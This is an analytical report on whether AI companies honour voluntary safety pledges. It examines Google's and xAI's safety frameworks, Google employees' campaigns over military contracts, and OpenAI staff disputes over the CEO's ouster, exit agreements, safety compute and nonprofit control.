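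The first charge is weak. Google promised to assess the risks before release and says it did. The text also calls for companies to report publicly on their models, but it sets no deadline. The second charge is stronger, although Google could argue that a general description of how it works with outsiders is enough and that it never promised to name the testers of each model.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME, after earlier declining to tell reporters, that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute and three named companies, among others. But the institute had received it only after the public release. Google had little reason to volunteer this, so the letter and TIME's questions about it probably prompted the disclosure.

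Google published all of its fuller safety reports before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted them. The press criticism in April might have, but Google had said early that month that it would publish a report once the model was no longer experimental.

Google's later conduct gives little sign that it accepted the parliamentarians' demands. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, it released an upgrade to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance improves materially. When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been using the new model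 all along. If so, users had a new frontier model for a week before Google published its safety report. The previous year's gap was longer, at 22 days, but the dispute was much the same, over when a model counts as released.

The parliamentarians also had little power over Google. Only a government with a majority could turn their demands into law, and TIME reports that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align with the Trump administration. PauseAI's British director said the group had chosen Google partly because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London. Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published its safety report for a research tool 22 days after release and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

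### xAI's missed deadline

In time for the French summit, xAI (2025) released an eight-page draft framework that left out the important numbers. For a test of practical virology skills, for instance, it gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, by 10 May.

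That date passed without a new version or any comment on xAI's official channels. The Midas Project pointed this out on 13 May, and news sites repeated it within a day. In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged the company to improve its draft. xAI (2025) issued a full framework on 20 August, more than three months after the Midas Project's notice.

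Public criticism may have helped push xAI to publish its framework, but an EU law is another possible explanation. The law's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter of a code that companies can use to show they comply. The framework appeared that same month, after critics had been complaining since May without any visible result. The timing favours the legal explanation, but large companies seldom write such a document in a few weeks, so xAI may have started on it while the critics were complaining.

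In its full framework, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the policy should address. But because the limit was numerical, outsiders could catch xAI breaking its own rule. About a week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

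A company that had written "unacceptably dishonest" instead of a number would have avoided this embarrassment. Public criticism can therefore encourage companies to be vague unless critics also penalize vagueness, which the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute try to do by giving vague policies lower grades.

Low grades don't seem to have worried xAI. It received a D in July 2025 and an F a year later, and it didn't answer the institute's survey for the 2026 edition. The grades are a weak punishment mainly because nobody the company depends on has to act on them.

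### The hosts move on

By the deadline, the two governments that had collected the promises had other concerns. Britain had elected a new government in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol that December. British officials were still adding signatories three days before the French summit, although several existing signatories had not yet produced anything.

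The focus of the summits also changed. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with jobs, investment and the public benefits of AI high on its agenda. New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later, with more emphasis on economic development and access to the technology. The shift had begun by 2024, when leaders in Seoul described the summits as a forum for safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

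Neither France nor India appears to have asked the signatories for a public account of what they had done. Nobody had given either host that task, and for France it would have meant embarrassing Mistral, a French company. The summits therefore gave companies a deadline for publishing something, but the hosts did little to put pressure on those that published nothing.

Nonprofits took over much of the checking. In terms of the earlier inequality, this raised the chance that somebody would notice a breach, but nonprofits could do very little to penalize companies themselves. They could not withhold contracts or propose laws, so they needed journalists, legislators or companies' own staff to act on what they found. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying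 so, and the best evidence he offered was that five of the nine companies had answered.

Few people read the policies closely, so watchdog groups cannot rely on a wider audience to scrutinize them. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained on the day of the announcement that people noticed whether a company had a safety plan but paid almost no attention to what it said or whether the company followed it. If he was right, a company could satisfy most people by publishing almost any document and calling it a safety plan. He tried to fill this gap with AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed companies' safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of July 2026 he had last updated it in September 2025. A watchdog that depends on one person or a few donors can shut down more quickly than a government department.

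### When the law asks for the same document

California's law, in force since January 2026, also obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. xAI (2025) reissued its framework two days before the law took effect, with a statement that it complied. The Future of Life Institute lists similar laws in New York and Illinois, some of which had yet to take effect. Under the California law and the EU code, companies are expected to set thresholds much like those in the Seoul text, so a framework published or updated in 2026 by a large American company is weak evidence of whether the company fears its critics.

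Gallagher argues that legislators built the laws on the companies' existing policies because they needed the industry's cooperation to pass anything. If so, the Seoul commitments may have had more effect by giving legislators a model to copy than by making companies afraid to break them.

A company now takes a legal risk when it writes a strict framework, because California can penalise it for failing to follow its own rules. Companies could respond by promising less, as some firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure did when they dropped their climate targets. Informal pressure would then matter most in shaping the frameworks' content, which the laws largely leave to the companies.

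Signatories that these laws probably don't cover would be a better test of informal pressure. Naver and G42 published frameworks before any of the laws applied, and neither is likely to be a main target of a law about the largest American developers. If they update their frameworks and follow them, fear of a California lawsuit won't be the obvious explanation.

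## Google and its staff from 2018 to 2026

Google employees campaigned against Pentagon AI contracts in 2018 and 2026. Google gave up the first contract but signed the second. Sundar Pichai was chief executive both times. Comparing these two cases avoids some of the problems of comparing firms that sell different things, although much else changed at Google in those eight years.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

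The US military used Project Maven's analysis of drone footage to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees opposed Google's role in the project, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026). They wanted Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

Management at first stood by the project, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. After the petition in April and dozens of resignations in May, Google decided not to renew the contract, and it left the project in 2019.

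The AI principles of June 2018 gave staff less than they had asked for. According to Kelleher, Google said it would not pursue technology likely to cause overall harm or technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights, in addition to the limits on weapons and surveillance. But Google could go ahead with harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai also said that Google might still work with the military on cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare.

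The order of events suggests that staff pressure changed Google's decision. Management defended the contract, thousands of people objected, some of them left, and management gave way within about two months. The case is informative because Google seems to have misjudged its staff and had to back down. But Google was a consumer company with a reputation to protect, and bad publicity might have had some effect even without the resignations. Some of its leaders may also have been glad of a reason to stop. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had its own policy against military use of its technology.

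The Pentagon seems to have believed that the staff were responsible for Google's withdrawal in 2018. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the contract after employees protested. Some feared that it would back out again. These officials had no reason to flatter Google's activists, so their caution is better evidence of the protest's effect than the activists' account. Google therefore also lost some of the Pentagon's trust for nearly eight years because of the protest.

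### The pledge in its quiet years

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Google may have given up its chance at the contract mainly because of its new pledge. It may instead have withdrawn mainly because it could not have carried out the contract alone, in which case the principles were a more flattering explanation.

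Google later returned to defence work. It and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military. In December 2022 the Pentagon made Google one of four suppliers in a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Neither contract clearly breached the pledge, since injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of data storage or general-purpose software. Customers decide how to use such products, and Google often can't see how they are used.

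In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Nimbus, as The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work. The dismissals made protest riskier, but they also made other employees aware of Nimbus. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, says she first learned of it from news of the dismissals, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She says the London office had no protest movement at the time.

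In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such work violated Google's AI principles, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They also wanted Google to review how military clients used DeepMind's technology and to set up a new governance body. Google took no decisive action.

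The 2024 letter is the clearest case of employees trying to enforce the pledge while it was in effect. The principles gave the signers a common standard, as the theory would predict, but not evidence. Google maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. The signers could cite press reports about Israeli targeting but had no access to the customer's systems. Google may also have had all the evidence it needed and judged that 200 signatures were not much of a threat.

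### How the pledge ended

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, explained their position in a blog post that day. Their main argument, quoted in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), was that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

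The post did not mention that Google had removed the list. Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, complained about this in a letter to Pichai on 19 February, which the Office of Senator Markey (2025) published. They asked seven questions and set a deadline of 7 March. The questions included why Google had removed the limits, whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The senators belonged to the minority party and could not compel Google to answer.

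Google's argument about democracies supports supplying weapons to democratic governments, but it is a much weaker reason to drop a limit on surveillance that violates international norms. A company could keep that limit and still help its own country's armed forces. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but as something that Google's "appropriate human oversight" should respect. Employees could check whether a project was on the old list, but under the new wording they would mostly have to argue about what is appropriate.

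The removal came 15 days after President Trump took office. Love and colleagues place it in a wider shift among large technology companies, several of which were cutting diversity programmes that the new administration opposed. Google's post also introduced its annual report on responsible AI, so the report's schedule may partly explain the date. In either case, the removal fits poorly with the theory's prediction that companies would withdraw pledges in quiet periods. National newspapers covered the change the same day, and senators wrote within weeks. Few of the people who noticed had any way to penalise Google.

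Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, said the decision erased the work of many people at the company and that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill. No staff campaign on the scale of the one in 2018 followed. One reason may be that employees had nothing specific to stop, since Google had changed a web page rather than announced a contract. One DeepMind developer told The National that hundreds of employees signed petitions about military work in these years and raised the matter at staff meetings, where management gave them "non-answers".

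### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept terms allowing any lawful use of their technology, and Anthropic was refusing. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. They wanted Google to rule out both surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight, the same limits Anthropic was defending. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Other Google employees signed a public letter with OpenAI staff.

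Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind over the deal, later wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign such an agreement (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). If other employees heard the same assurance, they would have had good reason to wait, since people seldom risk their jobs to prevent something their managers say won't happen.

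News of a likely deal with the Pentagon leaked in April, and close to 600 employees signed an open letter opposing it, but Google still signed the deal. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to Nolan, it states that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that people do not adequately supervise. Experts told her that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

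Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, read the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He warned that the comparison was uncertain because OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

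Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. The open letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously, but Google did not change its position.

In its defence, Google told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract by the same process, which includes checks against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, according to Financial Express. It has also said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It says employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that nobody has established that Google's models select targets on their own.

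Bloomberg reported that in February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. If the review was the real reason, Google refused some weapons work without a public campaign by its staff, a year after deleting its promise to refuse such work. But a review can only stop projects whose purpose Google knows, and the classified agreement does not require the Pentagon to tell the company what each use is for.

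| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff opposed | An existing contract for drone-footage analysis | A proposed agreement for classified use of general-purpose models |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Close to 600 before the deal, about 1,000 later |
| Resignations | Dozens within weeks | A few known by name, over about six months |
| Google's pledge on weapons | Not yet written | Withdrawn almost 15 months earlier |
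| Rival suppliers | Others willing to do military work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed and kept the agreement |

Employees won the first campaign before the pledge existed and lost the second after it was gone, so neither was an attempt to enforce a pledge in force. The years in between are a better test of the pledge. In that period, one expensive decision, on the cloud contract, may have been due to the pledge, and one staff letter failed.

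### Resignations and a union

Turner resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. Liguori resigned later that month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had been working on power grids and used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public. She had also helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February. She now thinks petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike.

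On 5 May, about a week after the Pentagon agreement, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 DeepMind staff in London. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the workers wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its abandoned promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Some were considering a "research strike", in which they would stop work that significantly improves products such as Gemini.

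CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the union drive to Google's abandonment of the pledge in 2025, before the Pentagon deal. The two unions had also made an earlier application concerning Google UK, and the Central Arbitration Committee published its *CAC Outcome* (2025) on that application in November 2025. If the CWU is right, withdrawing the pledge did hurt Google, but the effect took more than a year to appear. However, the union has an interest in presenting its campaign as the defence of a broken promise, and other members joined mainly because of the war in Gaza.

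The 98% vote for a union was among CWU members at DeepMind, so press reports that 98% of staff had voted for one were misleading. The reports also don't give the number who voted. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a 20-working-day negotiating period, which the parties could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union.

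By December a ballot was near. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 people if more of them voted for it than against it. Organisers hoped that more than half the office would vote.

Winning recognition would not give the union a say over military contracts. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and Google argues that negotiations must be limited to those subjects. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law confines union influence to matters such as working conditions. Those might include a right to refuse particular projects, but almost certainly not a ban on selling to the Pentagon.

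A union could still ease the free-rider problem because it can organise a ballot on stopping work and pay for lawyers, while an open letter shows only how many people are willing to sign. Semafor suggests a union could also embarrass Google, but adds that the company might respond by investing less in Britain.

Google has been more accommodating where the law requires it. In November it agreed to give a different union, Prospect, access to its British staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind. Google said it signed to comply with new employment legislation. Access lets a union recruit members and hold meetings in the company's offices, but does not give it a right to bargain.

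Liguori's departure may have won a smaller concession. She published DeepMind's employment contract, which contains a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Steinhorn, whose account relies on Liguori and union supporters, reports that Google is now looking to amend the clause for existing contracts too. If the change goes ahead, one resignation will have achieved something that 1,000 signatures did not, though Google could make this change easily and without giving up a customer.

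### Why the second campaign failed

Many of the people involved think employees have lost power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff and made organising harder. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also thought that automation and shrinking workforces had made it harder to push back. The layoffs across the industry are publicly documented, but the evidence for their effect on this campaign is testimony like this.

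DeepMind doesn't fit this explanation well. Steinhorn's sources say it has had no layoffs in years, its managers worry about losing people, and its researchers are hard to replace. Its employees should therefore have been less afraid than others, and they do seem to have been bolder, since the union drive and the best-known resignations came from DeepMind. Google still signed. Fear of unemployment may explain why fewer engineers protested across the company, but it can't explain why management was prepared to annoy the scarce researchers who did.

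Perhaps too few of Google's staff were prepared to leave. None of its most prominent AI leaders publicly threatened to resign, although Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. A company can more easily lose three researchers than the person who runs its main AI project. We can't know whether anyone senior threatened to resign in private, but nothing in the contract's weak terms suggests it.

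Laura Nolan also says that Google closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. She had left over Maven, so she probably did not see most of this herself. Other restrictions are better documented. The 2024 dismissals are public, and Liguori published the contract with the non-disparagement clause. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, which Google disputes. Despite these obstacles, 600 people signed a letter before the deal was complete.

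Some employees may never have heard about the agreement. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that Google had not clearly informed staff that it was negotiating or had signed, and that its memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the deal. Many people did not know about the letter either. It is plausible that staff were unaware, and in the simple model of when a pledge holds, this would lower the chance of noticing. But the international press covered the deal, and nobody has surveyed Google's staff on how many missed it. When a company tells its employees nothing, it is also hard for outsiders to judge whether they did not know or did not care.

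Another possibility is that the workforce changed. Alphabet employed about twice as many people in 2026 as in 2018, so at least half of them had joined since. Some may have chosen Google knowing that it sold cloud services to armed forces. Others joined DeepMind because they believed in AI for the benefit of humanity, and feel betrayed. No published evidence compares the views of newer and longer-serving employees, so the effect of turnover is unknown. Too few people resigned or lost their jobs over military work to change the average opinion among such a large staff, but losing them could still matter if they were the ones who knew how to run a campaign.

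The position of Google's rivals is much better documented. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms before Google, and Semafor counted seven companies with such agreements by early May. Google could tell its staff that a refusal would not keep AI out of classified networks. Employees who wanted to leave on principle also had fewer employers to choose from, since Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory known to have refused. But Google had willing rivals in 2018 too. Amazon and Microsoft both competed for the $10 billion cloud contract after Google withdrew that year, and that did not bring Google back.

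The government's treatment of Anthropic was new. Besides labelling the company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months, Nolan writes. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In 2018 Google could refuse a contract and lose only that contract. By 2026 its cloud business had grown a great deal, and a refusal might also have lost it other government work and customers among defence contractors. Google's managers could see this danger in what was happening to Anthropic, a competitor.

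Official acts, and not just participants' memories, support this explanation, but no public document shows that fear of the same treatment was decisive for Google. The explanation also applies only to the agreement, because Google had withdrawn its pledge a year before the dispute with Anthropic, when no such threat was public. The change of administration and the prospect of more defence work may have led Google to withdraw the pledge, but the evidence for this is mainly timing.

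Google's leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people who had disliked military work came to think that democracies needed better weapons. Hassabis has said that the world has become more dangerous and that the survival of democratic values can no longer be taken for granted. The drone-swarm decision, if ethics was behind it, suggests that the company still had some scruples. However, leaders who wanted to support democratic armed forces could have bargained for binding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Google accepted weaker limits than its closest rival appears to have obtained. Google had reason to sign whether its leaders were acting on sincere belief or for profit, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more.

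The best-documented changes all gave Google more to lose by refusing. The claims that staff became weaker rely more on accounts from current and former staff. If Google did have more to lose, reviving the old mailing lists and gathering 4,000 names on a petition might not have been enough. Staff pressure in 2026 had to outweigh the risk of angering a government that had just acted against a company for refusing, rather than the value of one contract, as in 2018.

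## OpenAI and its staff from 2023 to 2025

Few people at Google were prepared to leave over the Pentagon agreement in 2026, but nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023, and the board gave in within days. The OpenAI staff wanted a dismissed chief executive back, however, and were not trying to enforce a safety pledge. Three later disputes, over exit agreements, computing power for safety research and control by a nonprofit, involved far fewer people and had mixed results.

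### The threat to leave for Microsoft

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had promised to hire anyone who came. The head of Salesforce offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers.

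Altman was back by Tuesday night. Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI could not withstand such an exodus. Three of the directors who had opposed him left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had a reputation for being friendlier to investors, joined it.

OpenAI had little to sell without its researchers and engineers, and 97% of the staff had signed. Microsoft's offer also eased the free-rider problem, because an employee who left could expect a job alongside her colleagues.

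Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On the day of the letter, Fortune (2023) reported that the sale would almost certainly not happen without Altman. After he returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it would go ahead. Owning shares usually discourages people from resigning, but these employees expected to lose money unless the board backed down, so their shares gave them a reason to threaten to resign.

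In their letter, the staff gave a different reason, accusing the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission. Many may have believed this, since the board had explained very little. Toner thinks fear mattered more. She said that employees had heard the company would collapse without Altman and that, once his return seemed likely, they feared retaliation if they had not supported him, according to Tong (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*. Toner lost her board seat in the affair, so she has a motive to doubt that staff sincerely preferred Altman. But Wccftech reports that some employees also describe pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused to sign, describes pressure too. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI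 #8*.

Employees had reasons of loyalty, money and fear to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how much each mattered. The timing is a little more informative, because the board was still refusing to give in on Monday night, when 747 people had already signed. Fear of Altman's return therefore probably explains the last signatures better than the first.

The threat may have been partly a bluff. According to Wccftech, one employee told reporters that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which had only verbally promised to match their pay. The directors were initially willing to see how many people would really leave, but they gave in before anyone had to leave.

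Toner's main charge was that Altman had lied to the board, as reported in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Both sides claimed to be defending the mission, so the staff's revolt was not simply a vote against safety. But the staff forced out directors who had tried to use the nonprofit's authority over the chief executive. Any later board would know that dismissing a popular leader could lead most of the staff to leave, which makes a promise of independent oversight harder to keep.

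### Exit agreements that put shares at risk

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to admit that the agreement existed (passage quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). OpenAI told employees that they would forfeit their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

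Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May and said he had not known about the provision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that he and two other executives answered questions about it at the weekly staff meeting on Wednesday. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. NBC Los Angeles reports that OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the ban unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

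OpenAI had made no public pledge on the subject, so this dispute tests an audience's leverage over a company but doesn't show whether an audience can make a company keep its word. Several things favoured a quick result, including Vox's documents, which left little to argue about. Business Insider reports that one of them, from April 2023, carried Altman's signature and set up the holding company for OpenAI's shares. It gave the holding company sweeping powers over those shares. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read those passages, but it made his claim of ignorance awkward to repeat.

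The terms also threatened every employee who owned shares, including those with no interest in AI safety. Few safety pledges affect so many employees so directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that some current staff had objected to tying shares to silence. People who join young technology companies often accept a lower salary in return for shares that may become valuable. If the company can take the shares back, they are worth less to potential hires.

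OpenAI gave up little by backing down. It had never carried out the threat, and no customer or investor is known to have wanted the terms kept. It did lose a way to keep former staff quiet, which may have been valuable but was hard to defend in public. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", so managers may have worried about lawsuits as well as their reputation. They also faced criticism over the departure of safety researchers and over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's, and the terms were the easiest of the three problems to fix.

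### The promised computing power

The exit agreements had helped to hide a broken promise. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the 20% of computing power it was promised, but they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both.

Management reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power delayed more ambitious work.

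The November revolt may have made the shortage worse. Sutskever, who led the team with the researcher Jan Leike, never returned to work after voting to dismiss Altman. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to get computing power for it. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the staff weakened the team that depended on OpenAI's main safety promise by bringing Altman back.

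Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work.

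Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work needed to keep improving, with more emphasis on testing models under development. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by August 2024.

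The departures included some well-known scientists, but they don't seem to have done OpenAI lasting commercial harm. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in November 2024 and $500 billion a year later. The departures may still have done some harm, since OpenAI might have grown even faster if its safety researchers had stayed.

The safety team had little leverage because management had already declined to support its work. If the staff had quit in November 2023, OpenAI would have lost the people who built its products. When the safety researchers resigned, it mostly lost safety research, which matters a great deal to the public but brings in little revenue. Hirschman's worry also applies, because the employees most likely to object to the next broken safety promise had left.

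The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, to be spent over four years, and it has since acquired far more. It could still claim to have spent that amount on safety research elsewhere in the company by the time the four years end in July 2027. But nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim, and OpenAI has disbanded the team best placed to dispute it.

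### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, which suggests that they still feared retaliation after the exit terms changed.

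The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable while governments did not oversee them, but that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from speaking. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles: not to ban criticism about risks; to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body; to support a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

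In response, an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to rule out agreements that would stop staff from voicing safety concerns in public. Both steps resemble the demands, although neither company accepted the fourth principle. The earlier scandal over exit agreements could explain both steps just as well as the demands do.

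Legislators took more interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about the insiders' warnings and reminded him that he had told the Senate it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including tests before release. In September one of the signatories, William Saunders, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself. Saunders (2024) asked for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency. He had no leverage over OpenAI after leaving, but he could still give information to people who might gain it.

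### Who kept the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 former employees joined academics and civil society groups in an open letter, Not For Private Gain, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court for misusing their assets. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and works in California, so both attorneys general had authority over it.

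OpenAI reversed course on 5 May and said the nonprofit would stay in control, while the business under it would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The attorneys general eventually said they would not oppose the revised plan, and OpenAI completed it in October, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

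Altman credited both civic leaders and the attorneys general but didn't say whether either group would have been enough alone. OpenAI had a motive to mention civic leaders, since a company looks better if it has listened to the public than if a regulator has forced it to act. But the attorneys general might have asked less of OpenAI if nobody had been watching them.

In a letter to California's attorney general ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) complained about its detractors, especially Musk, and pointed out that it had increased its contact with nonprofits and set up a commission to learn from civic leaders. OpenAI evidently thought that an official with power over its plans would care how it treated its critics. Public opinion may therefore have mattered partly because the attorneys general were paying attention to it.

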